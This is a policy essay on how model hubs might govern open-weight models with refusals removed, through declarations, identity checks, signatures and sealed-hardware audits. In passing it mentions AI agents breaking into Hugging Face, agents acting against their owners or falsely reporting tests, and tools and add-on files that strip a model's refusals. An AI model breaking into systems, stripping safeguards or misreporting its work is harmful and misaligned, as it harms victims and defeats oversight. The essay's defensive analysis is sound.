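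The base model, GLM-5.3, is capable enough for this to matter. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which it exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Nobody outside the hub has published a comparison of Audnai's two GLM-5.3 files. They may differ in ways that justified treating them differently, but the visible differences are the label and the gate.

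If Hugging Face removed the model because of its label, it applied the rule unevenly. Other accounts marketed models for offensive cyber use, and those models stayed up. One GLM-5.3 derivative was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed it had produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

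### Why people want models that do not refuse

The phrase "offensive cyber" is weaker evidence of bad intent than it sounds. Security firms use the term "offensive security" for authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, often with the same tools criminals use. Gorwa and Veale give the example of Metasploit, a toolkit on GitHub that professional testers use routinely and that includes the exploits behind the worldwide WannaCry ransomware attack. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's code demonstrating flaws in Microsoft's email server, and security researchers protested. Publishing such code after a fix is available is normal practice in their field.

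Refusals can also hinder defence. In July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked commercial models to help analyse the attack logs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the models' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in-house. Neither account describes that copy of GLM-5.2 as abliterated. The episode supports the complaint that refusals block legitimate work, but an ordinary open-weight model was enough in this case.

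Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a widely used tool for removing refusals, objects more broadly. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI models may say, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power. In the same report, the head of an AI security company said that unrestricted models help to catch criminals, and a terrorism researcher said that police may use them to simulate attacks. NPR also found a forum user recommending Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. The legitimate and malicious users would want much the same model, and a hub could not tell from the uploader's declaration which of them was downloading it.

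### Could a duty to declare reward euphemism?

The October case suggests an argument against compulsory declarations, although it is an inference from one unexplained removal. Suppose an uploader could honestly describe the same file as "for offensive cyber" or as an "unrestricted assistant". If only the first description makes removal more likely, she has a reason to choose the second. Requiring her to state a purpose does not change this, because she can declare "general research" and nobody can easily prove that it was not her purpose. The hub would end up removing the models whose uploaders described them most clearly, including some made for legitimate testers, and keeping equally capable ones with vague labels.

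Researchers count abliterated models by searching for that word, and a cautious business can avoid a model whose page states that its refusals have been removed. Deleting models because of such disclosures would be unfair, and it would also lead uploaders to stop making them. There would be just as many abliterated models, but they would be harder to count and avoid.

The other openly labelled models complicate this argument, because they would also have been removed if honest labels reliably led to removal. Their makers evidently think an honest label gains them more users than it loses. Enforcement may have been too rare to change how people describe their models. If so, more consistent enforcement would give uploaders more reason to use euphemisms, making it harder to have both strict enforcement and honest labels.

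The best reply is that a euphemism also shrinks the uploader's audience. People put "offensive cyber" in a model's name so that users who want it can find it. An uploader who has to call it a general assistant loses some of those users, probably the less expert ones, who would gain most from a ready-made tool. On this view the rule works even when everybody lies, because it restricts how models are advertised. The argument is good for models marketed to beginners but weaker for a skilled group that circulates the link privately.

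A hub could avoid much of the problem by asking about facts before it asks about purposes. For example, it could ask whether the uploader removed or weakened the base model's refusals, then check the answer by sending both models the same requests. If a truthful "yes" led to a warning label or a gate, and a false "no" led to removal, uploaders would be safer telling the truth. The hub could still take down a model whose page promoted crime. Some uploaders would probably answer readily because they advertise low refusal rates, as Audnai does with its 7.5% figure.

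### GPT-4chan and the limits of a gate

GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from a hateful message board, is a useful test because he concealed very little. A Hugging Face employee later acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that staff should have asked him to delay it. Hugging Face knew what the model was and could have discussed its purpose with him in advance.

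The argument over access took place on the model's own page. In KCramer's thread *Decision to Post*, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained that the company had first kept the model online because it might help researchers study such language and because it had outperformed two better-known models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. A commenter who identified herself as a doctor and safety researcher proposed stricter access, with applicants describing their research and signing an agreement on use. She modelled this on the rules for MIMIC, a collection of hospital records that also requires a course in research ethics. Her proposal was about the closest anyone in the debate came to a signed statement of purpose, and the downloader would have signed it.

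Hugging Face rushed out a gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon disabled access altogether. Its notice, which The Gradient reproduced, referred to the model's "research scope" and listed hate speech among the harmful uses. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the same page, Kilcher asked for another chance and offered to accept any conditions, warnings or registration the company wanted. Another participant suggested a stronger gate where users would state their planned research. Hugging Face staff replied that they were blocking the model indefinitely because no licence or gate would "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes".

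Hardly any control on a dual-use tool could meet that standard, and Hugging Face now recommends gates for models with dual-use concerns. But the staff correctly saw that the uploader's purpose did not determine what others would use the model for. Kilcher could not confine the model to research by sincerely stating that purpose, and sincere statements from every downloader would not have confined it either if one of them passed the file on. Users had already put copies on the Internet Archive, where anyone could download them without stating a purpose.

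### End-use statements in export control

Export controls offer an analogy for declarations of purpose that officials can check, though the rules were written for shipments to known recipients. A company exporting sensitive goods, such as precision machine tools, may need a government licence, and the authority may ask for an end-use statement. In it, the buyer or final recipient gives its name and address, describes what it will do with the goods and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. The United States has a form for this, BIS-711, which the purchaser and final recipient both sign.

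Officials can compare the names with lists of restricted parties and visit the premises before they grant a licence. They can visit again after delivery to check that the machine is where the buyer said it would be. Front companies do obtain goods for buyers who could not get a licence, but officials can expose a false statement if they find the factory empty or the machine missing.

An uploader's declaration lacks most of these features. The uploader, who is in the exporter's position, would be signing for recipients she has never met. A downloaded file has no single location to inspect, and a recipient who passes on a copy still has the original. The volume is also very different. At the rate ThreatDown reported, self-labelled guardrail-free models are downloaded about 730,000 times a day. One signature could cover a user's repeat downloads, but a hub could not investigate even a small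 fraction of that number.

A closer equivalent would put the duty on the recipient. For a few of the most dangerous models, a hub could admit only named institutions that signed for their own use and agreed to inspections. A security firm or a university could meet those terms, but most independent researchers could not. Each institution would also have to keep the file from leaking, because anyone could use a public copy without signing.

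## Verifying who the uploader is

A hub cannot hold uploaders to their attestations without some idea of who they are. It also needs to notice when an account impersonates somebody else. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, and the US government has tried to extend their methods to cloud computing. No hub appears to use the full procedure for its uploaders, so the experience of banks and cloud providers applies to hubs only by analogy.

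### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her small company. The bank asks for the company's name, address and registration number, and for her own name, address, date of birth and official identity number. It then verifies these details, for instance by examining her passport and searching the company register.

Next, the bank identifies the people behind the company, known as its beneficial owners. In the US, it must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, as well as whoever controls it. Without this step, a criminal could hide behind a company whose registered director had never met him.

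The bank then decides how closely to check the customer. A tile importer with one supplier in Spain is a low risk. If the money passes through countries known for laundering, the bank does "enhanced due diligence" and might ask for proof of where the money came from. While the account is open, the bank also compares the payments with the business she described. If the tile company starts receiving dozens of cash deposits from strangers, the bank reports this to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the US Treasury that collects such reports.

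Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, use these duties as a model for AI and describe how they worked in practice. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split larger sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring that Congress eventually made a crime. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, though the figure comes from a company that sells compliance services.

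### Extending the checks to cloud computing

Cloud providers often rent out servers by the hour, so an attacker can use an American server to break into a network and switch to another server before investigators identify him. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 13984, to propose rules for US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computers on which customers run their own software. The providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

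The department took three years to publish a draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Under the draft, providers would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. They would then verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers could use documents or other evidence, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have to decide in advance what to do when a check failed, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely, and how a legitimate customer could get a mistake corrected.

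The draft applied identity checks to free-trial users as well as paying customers. It left out national identity numbers because public comments had persuaded the department that verifying them would be unduly burdensome. Providers would verify only foreigners, so a foreign attacker could avoid the check by posing as an American. The bureau asked for comments on whether the data would let providers distinguish foreigners from Americans. Some commenters on an earlier version thought skilled attackers would get past any identity check.

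A second executive order, from October 2023, added a requirement that providers tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on their customers' certifications about such models. Under that proposal, the government would have depended on customer attestations that providers passed on without checking.

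The draft would probably not have covered an ordinary upload to a hub, because storing model files for download does not let the uploader run software on the hub's machines. It might have covered Spaces, a Hugging Face service that runs users' programs on its servers.

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover far fewer customers and require more information from them. A provider would check only customers whose total computing passed a threshold, which could start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. These customers would provide incorporation papers, lists of directors, and the home addresses and government identity numbers of their beneficial owners, and would describe in general terms how they planned to use the computing. The provider would compare the names with sanctions lists and report high-risk cases to the government. It would not need to read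 customers' data, because its billing records already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the stated purpose is hard to verify, and that customers could split a training run between several providers, much as bank customers split their deposits.

One reason to prefer controls on rented chips over controls on exported ones is that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. A published model can't be recalled either.

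### The cloud rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on identity checks for cloud customers seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but no final version appears to have followed. The duty to report AI training lost its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order.

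In November 2026 the same bureau issued a different kind of rule. Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they had been renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. To show that they did not know, exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping.

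The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it had supported a bill that would give it the power to regulate it. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

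The November rule also removed a Biden-era export control on the weights of the most advanced models, though that control had exempted published weights. US customer checks therefore apply to companies that supply or rent out large amounts of computing power, and the new rule does not require hubs to find out who publishes a model.

Even a thorough check on a customer can miss what the customer does afterwards. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is now suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, although its name was known and officials could visit its premises. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

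### The same steps on a hub

Identification and verification would be the easiest steps to transfer to hubs. People already open an account before they upload, and the hub could ask for a name and pay a specialist firm to check a document. If each check cost $2, which is an assumption, checking all 18 million Hugging Face users would cost $36 million, about a quarter of the company's annualised revenue. Most of that would be wasted, because many users only download and most uploaded models are harmless.

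When a company uploads a model, it makes sense to ask who its beneficial owners are. This would show, for example, whether a new firm was publishing on behalf of a company under sanctions. But some organisation accounts belong to a few friends who merge models together and have no shares. For these accounts, it is useful to ask instead who can publish from them.

To sort uploaders by risk, a hub would have to assess the file, whereas a bank mostly assesses the customer. A stranger who uploads a spelling corrector needs no identity check, but a well-known account that uploads a capable model with its refusals removed might. Egan and Heim's computing threshold, like the EU's threshold for people who modify models, would miss the second upload. A better trigger for identity checks would depend on both the capability of the base model and the kind of change the uploader made. The hub could read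 the base model's name from the model card. If it suspected that the card was false, it could compare the weights with those of known models, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to the original.

Uploaders could try a version of structuring. Instead of a complete model, someone could publish a small add-on file that removes the model's refusals when a user combines it with the official weights. A rule that covered only complete models or large files would miss it.

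The analogy fails most clearly on monitoring. The tile importer's bank sees every payment, and a cloud provider sees how much computing each customer uses. A hub sees the upload and a count of downloads, but not what people do with the file on their own machines. It can still watch the account, and could notice, for example, that an uploader had replaced the weights after a review or that a new account's downloads had jumped overnight.

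A hub can report malware to the police, but no agency seems to collect reports of suspicious model uploads the way the US Treasury collects reports from banks. A reporting system would need such an agency and a definition of a suspicious upload. Abliteration alone would be a poor criterion, because thousands of models are abliterated and security testers use some of them.

An identity check, like an attestation, has to come before publication to prevent anything. A later check can still work on a cloud customer, who can lose access to their machines the same day and usually has a business that depends on them. An uploader pays nothing and may upload only once, and copies of the model remain if the hub closes the account. After publication, knowing the uploader's name could help a court find them or help the hub keep them from returning.

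However, hubs do not always try to keep people out. Transformer found in June 2026 that most of the users it had identified in an earlier investigation of deepfake nude tools still appeared to have Hugging Face accounts, although the company had removed some or all of their files. Identity checks would not have kept these users out while the hub let them keep their accounts.

### A ladder of assurance

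Hubs can choose among identity checks that vary in cost and in what they prove. The table lists five, from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Check | What it shows | Threat it meets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read messages sent there | Crude automated sign-ups; losing contact with an uploader | Anyone can get a new address in minutes |
| Organisation's domain | The account holder controls the organisation's web or email address | Impersonation of a laboratory or university | Lookalike addresses; no help with individuals |
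| Payment card | A bank or card company has issued the card | One person opening hundreds of accounts | Stolen and prepaid cards; excludes people without cards |
| Government document | A legal name, if the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant | Banned uploaders returning; uploaders who count on never being traced | Forged, stolen and borrowed documents |
| In-person check | The applicant matches the document | Stolen documents and faked video calls | Paid stand-ins; cost and travel |

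A stricter identity check doesn't protect better against every threat. If someone claims to be uploading for OpenAI, a passport shows who they are but not whether OpenAI authorized the upload. Proof that they control an OpenAI email address would be better evidence, and it costs almost nothing. A university group could use its university's domain, which would also give the hub a department to contact after the doctoral student who uploaded the model leaves.

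Requiring a payment card lets a hub rely on identity checks that a bank has already done. The hub itself learns little, but police with the right legal order could ask the bank who the cardholder is. A small charge would also make it costly to open accounts in bulk, although requiring a card would exclude students and others who have no card that works abroad.

An email address and a long record of uploads may be enough for a pseudonymous hobbyist who fine-tunes models on short stories. If she wanted to publish a highly capable model with its refusals removed, the hub could reasonably ask for more. A third party could check her passport and tell the hub only that it had done so, which would keep her legal name off the hub's servers. In-person checks would make sense for at most a handful of releases a year, and the laboratories behind those releases are usually easy to find anyway.

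Whichever check the hub uses, a verified uploader can still leave the attestation blank or fill it with errors.

### The repository that copied OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. An account called Open-OSS soon published a repository with the same name. According to The Hacker News (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's model card nearly word for word and told users to run an included script to set up the model. On Windows, the script downloaded malware that took screenshots and collected data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and the chat service Discord. The script fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository.

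The repository reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before the company disabled it. The attackers may have inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so there could be far fewer real victims than downloads. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, all from one other account. Several used the names of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and one was advertised as "uncensored".

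Of the checks in the table, proof that an organisation controls its domain is most relevant to this attack, because the impostor could not have shown control of OpenAI's. But the impostor never claimed that domain. It used the name Open-OSS, which sounds like a plausible open-source project, and only visitors who look for a verification badge would notice that it was missing. The hub itself would have to act on the result of the check. For example, it could hold back any repository that copied the name and card of a verified organisation's model until someone had reviewed it.

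The hub could also keep models from new, unverified accounts off the trending list. This would have prevented the attackers from reaching much of their audience, and honest newcomers could still publish. It would burden uploaders much less than asking all of them for a passport, and the check would apply where the hub itself promotes a model to strangers.

A document check might have deterred the attackers, but criminals who steal passwords can probably also get someone else's passport. Scanning the script would have worked regardless of who uploaded it. The case is only partly about capable models, because ordinary malware caused the harm and OpenAI's real model does nothing dangerous. But an impostor could use the same method to spread a tampered copy of a capable model.

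### When an AI agent runs the account

When a coding agent uploads a model and writes its card, the hub has to decide whose identity to check. Egan and Heim briefly raise a related problem for cloud providers, where an AI system might try to obtain computing power, for example to run copies of itself. They therefore want providers to ensure that whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity.

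The same rule would suit hubs. An agent cannot pay a fine or answer a summons, so hubs should verify the identity of the person or organisation that gave the agent access. The company that trained the underlying model is a poor substitute because it usually knows nothing about the upload and, if the agent runs on open weights, may have no way to find out.

A hub could do this with access tokens, the long passwords that let software act for an account. The account holder would create a separate token for each agent, and the hub would record the token used to publish each file and label the upload as automated. If an agent reported a test it had never run, the account holder would be responsible for the false report. Otherwise, anyone could disown a false attestation by blaming an agent, though the rule may seem harsh to a hobbyist who trusted her software. Large companies may run hundreds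 of agents from one account, so the hub should also ask them to name a person responsible for what the agents publish.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent acts against its owner's wishes or uses a stolen token. An identity check at sign-up would then attach an innocent person's verified name to the upload. This is a realistic worry for Hugging Face, which autonomous agents broke into in July 2026. For capable models, the hub could ask a person to confirm each publication with a physical security key or fingerprint reader. That would show that somebody was present, although they might still approve an attestation without reading it.

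### Suppliers who already have to identify themselves

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, is probably the closest working parallel to combining an attestation with an identity check. It covers online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. Before a trader can offer anything, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, telephone number and email address, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, payment account details, and any entry in a trade register. The trader must also sign a self-certification committing to offer only products or services that comply with EU law.

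The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that a trader's identifying information is reliable and complete, for example by searching free official databases or asking for documents. It must suspend traders who don't correct wrong information. Buyers can see the trader's name, contact details and self-certification.

The marketplace does not have to test a kettle before a trader sells it, because the law relies on buyers and officials being able to find the trader if the kettle catches fire. A similar approach would suit hubs, which could check who made an attestation without repeating the tests. But a promise to comply with the law is less informative for a model than for a kettle, because kettles have detailed safety standards and most open-weight models have none. A hub would do better to ask for the specific statements about tests and safeguards described earlier.

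Article 30 itself applies to few uploads, if any. Most uploaders give their models away, and many don't run a business. It might cover someone who sold models to European consumers through a hub, but not a hobbyist who published an abliterated model for free. Small marketplaces are also exempt.

The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires marketplaces to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A hub could similarly verify accounts once their downloads passed a threshold. This would cover much of the activity with few checks, since a small share of publishers accounts for most downloads, at least among uncensored models. But verification would come too late for a capable model that many people download on its first day, so the hub would have to check the uploaders of such models in advance.

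China has gone further by making identity checks a general requirement. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, obliges services that let people publish information to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to those who do not provide them. Rules on user accounts from 2022 allow a service to verify people by mobile number or identity card number, and organisations by their official registration code. A mobile number can identify someone because Chinese telephone companies must verify their customers. Users can generally still appear under a pseudonym, but the company can identify them.

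These laws do not single out model hubs, but they seem to cover ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, because its users publish models and descriptions to the public. It is less clear how ModelScope verifies uploaders from abroad, who may have no Chinese mobile number. Nobody appears to have compared ModelScope with Hugging Face to see whether real-name registration reduces impersonation or changes which models people upload. The Chinese rules show that a large country can require identity checks, but not that the checks make a hub's models safer.

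### Checking the user instead

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes bank-style checks on the people who use biological AI tools. It argues that software cannot reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so the company hosting a design tool should pay more attention to who is using it. A researcher would apply through her university, company or hospital, which would confirm her identity, judge the proposed use and vouch for her. The host would decide which institutions to trust and require more of them for more powerful tools.

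The host would also screen the tool's outputs and watch for patterns over time. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher developing influenza vaccines, whose designs resemble viral proteins. The system would flag her designs, and a reviewer would see that they fitted her stated purpose. If someone who had said he was studying mitochondrial genomes produced similar designs, the mismatch would lead to a closer review. Hosts would share lists of people and institutions that had lost access, so that a banned user could not move to another tool.

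A declared purpose would mean more if the host could compare it with what the user does, which is possible only while the model stays on the host's servers. Anyone can already download RFdiffusion, one of the protein design tools that Feldman and colleagues name, and run it without a host.

Institutional vouching could work for uploaders. A university might vouch for a doctoral student who published a medical model and agree to answer questions about it later. If it repeatedly vouched for people who made false statements, the hub could stop accepting its word. The proposal would also let institutions sponsor independent researchers, but Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside biological research to use the most dangerous tools on their own. Many capable people on hubs have no institution, and few universities would want to answer for a hobbyist they don't know.

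## Signing a model file, under a name or a pseudonym

A hub can use an identity check to learn who opened an account, but the check does not tie what that person writes to any particular file, and it does not help someone who gets the model by torrent. A digital signature solves both problems. The signer computes it from the file and a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, wherever they got the file, and verification fails if even one byte has changed.

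The main method for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Its working group released a signing program in April 2025 and published the underlying format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June. The designers had model hubs in mind, but the methods for hiding a signer's name come from other fields and apply to hubs only by analogy.

### From a folder to a signature

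When a laboratory signs a new release, the signing program computes a hash, or fingerprint, for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the model card. It lists the hashes beside the file names in a manifest. One signature covers the whole manifest, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing each file separately would let someone combine genuine files from different releases into a model that nobody intended, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

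Next, the signer shows who she is. By default, the program uses Sigstore, a free signing service, and opens a browser window where she logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, the three options listed in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The company she picks, called the identity provider, returns a token confirming that she controls the account. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to her email address. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key so that it can't be stolen later.

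The certificate expires after ten minutes, but people may download the model for years, so the program also records the signature and certificate in a public log. Entries can be added to the log but not changed or removed. The log's timestamp lets downloaders confirm long afterwards that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. The laboratory can also search the log for signatures in its name that it never made. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that somebody has to search the log, because misconduct by the log or the certificate authority may otherwise go unnoticed.

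The signature is a small file stored beside the weights. To check it, a downloader runs the program and names the account she expects to have signed the model, and the program recomputes the fingerprints. The check failed when Red Hat reran it on a signed copy of one of IBM's Granite models after deleting a configuration file.

The program has no default for whose signature to accept. The impostor who copied OpenAI's model card in 2026 could have signed the malicious folder from his own account, and the signature would have been valid. Only a downloader who required the signature to come from an OpenAI account would have noticed. A hub could make this check for its visitors by comparing the signer's domain with the organisation named on the page.

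### "As attested by identity A"

A signed manifest contains no claim about tests or safeguards. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, proposes a common form for such claims, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A". Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes integrity claims that a model has a given fingerprint, provenance claims that someone made it by a given process from given inputs, and property claims that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. The hobbyist's refusal test result from earlier would become a property claim that the model with this fingerprint refused 148 of 200 requests from version 1.1 of a public set, as attested by her account.

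Under CoSAI's approach, readers decide for themselves which identities to trust, and they trust an identity less if it turns out to have made a false claim. Because no authority has to approve anyone, this suits a hub where most uploaders are not overseen by a regulator. However, losing trust is a penalty only for accounts that readers already trust to some degree.

A valid signature proves that somebody who could log in to account A approved this statement about these bytes at about the logged time. It doesn't show that the statement is true or that the account holder is honest. It also doesn't show that the account holder trained the model, since anyone can download a laboratory's weights and sign them. Someone else may have logged in to the account, because Sigstore accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of ownership.

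A laboratory that signs its releases can show that it did not publish somebody's altered copy. It also can no longer deny publishing the files it signed, which is the more useful effect for attestations. CoSAI claims too much when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

The signing program does not yet do everything CoSAI proposed. In October 2025, according to Sigstore, its developers still described signed model-card information as a plan. An uploader can already get much of the benefit by adding a completed attestation form to the folder before signing, because the manifest covers every file there. Correcting a typo would then require a new signature, which is inconvenient but leaves a public record that something changed.

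### When somebody compresses the model

Suppose the laboratory signs a model with one weight of 0.7314. The hobbyist quantises it, and her software rounds that weight to 0.75 and billions of others similarly. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but its fingerprint is completely different, so the laboratory's signature fails. It would fail in the same way if she had removed the refusals or planted a hidden fault, because the check only establishes whether two files are identical.

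CoSAI wants anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise modifies a model to sign the result. The hobbyist would sign a provenance claim listing the steps she took and the fingerprints of the laboratory's release, her short stories and her own file. A downloader could check her signature, follow the claim back to the laboratory's file and check the laboratory's signature on it. If she had merged several models, she would have to list them all.

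This chain restores some knowledge of where the model came from, but it relies on the hobbyist's word that she started from that release and made no other changes. How well others can check this depends on the change she made. Rounding follows a fixed rule, so someone with the same software can usually repeat it and compare fingerprints. Fine-tuning involves random choices and varies with the hardware, so repeating it will seldom produce the same bytes.

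Cryptographers are working on proofs that a training run took place as described. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that for a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest it covers, proving a sample of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 131 seconds. Fixing the weights in place beforehand took roughly two minutes per billion parameters. An uploader might one day use such a proof to show that a file came from the stated base model, though this would be a new use for the method.

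Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it unstated or call the model their own work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore sees a use for forensic methods that compare the weights of different models or look for marks hidden in them. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations and acknowledges that people can evade them with some effort. The main barrier, in its view, is getting the methods built into the platforms that distribute models.

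### Which hubs sign models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to do so. Downloaders check the signatures against NVIDIA's certificate, which doesn't involve any employee's email address. A screenshot in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Because the certificate is NVIDIA's, the badge shows that NVIDIA distributed the copy, but not that Meta released those exact bytes.

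NGC is a company's catalogue, so it is weak evidence about a hub where strangers upload models. Google's Kaggle is a closer comparison. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment there in which authors uploaded models as usual and the hub signed each one automatically under the uploader's Kaggle identity. It also says that OMS is integrated into Kaggle, but it describes a prototype and doesn't give the number of signed models.

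Automatic signing is probably the only kind that most hobbyists would use, since they wouldn't have to do anything. But the hub obtains the certificate and makes the signature, so anyone who took over the hub could sign in any uploader's name. The uploader may also never look at what is signed in her name. These weaknesses are acceptable for an integrity claim, but the uploader should sign an attestation about safety tests herself.

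Hugging Face does not appear to sign models automatically. In April 2025 Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) complained that neither Hugging Face nor Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had trained. Uploaders can add a signature file to their repositories without the hub's help, though few visitors would think to check it. NVIDIA may extend its signing practice to Hugging Face if the purchase goes through.

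### Running the test in sealed hardware

A signed test score is still only the signer's word, and outsiders can't rerun a test like the laboratory's 300 secret virus questions.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a way round this. It is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the computer's owner. The chip can sign a report of exactly which software it loaded, using a key that nobody can extract. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a TEE to test a language model. The auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions, and the developer sends in the encrypted weights, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed report that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. It then publishes the report in a public log.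 For an open-weight model, only the questions would need protecting.

The prototype ran on rented Amazon servers without graphics processors (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. At those rates, a test with 1,000 requests and 500-token answers would take about three days on the prototype and cost $29, which a laboratory could easily afford. On the GPU, it would take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents.

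Memory was a tighter limit, so Schnabl and colleagues had to use a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. The compression can also take place inside a TEE, which then issues a report linking the two versions' fingerprints, but a score for the compressed copy is still only approximate evidence about the original. Schnabl and colleagues note that the preparation step could also include fine-tuning. A laboratory could therefore show that the copy it tested for virus knowledge was its own release, fine-tuned not to refuse requests.

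Newer GPUs have their own TEEs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 7% overhead for running a complete system inside TEEs, with a language model answering from a searchable set of documents. Overhead should therefore matter less than it did in the Amazon prototype. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design that uses protected NVIDIA GPUs to certify properties of a model, such as how well it resists hostile instructions hidden in its input, without the vendor disclosing the weights. Very large models remain harder, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model.

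With a TEE, readers trust the hardware vendor (Amazon, in the prototype) instead of the uploader. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware, so the reports identify the software version, and readers can reject reports from a version with a known flaw. A cautious auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several makers. A forged score would then be less likely to go undetected, but the secret questions would leak if any one of the systems were breached.

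### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data they want to hide, and nobody has to trust a hardware vendor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test scores. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on each question and produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score.

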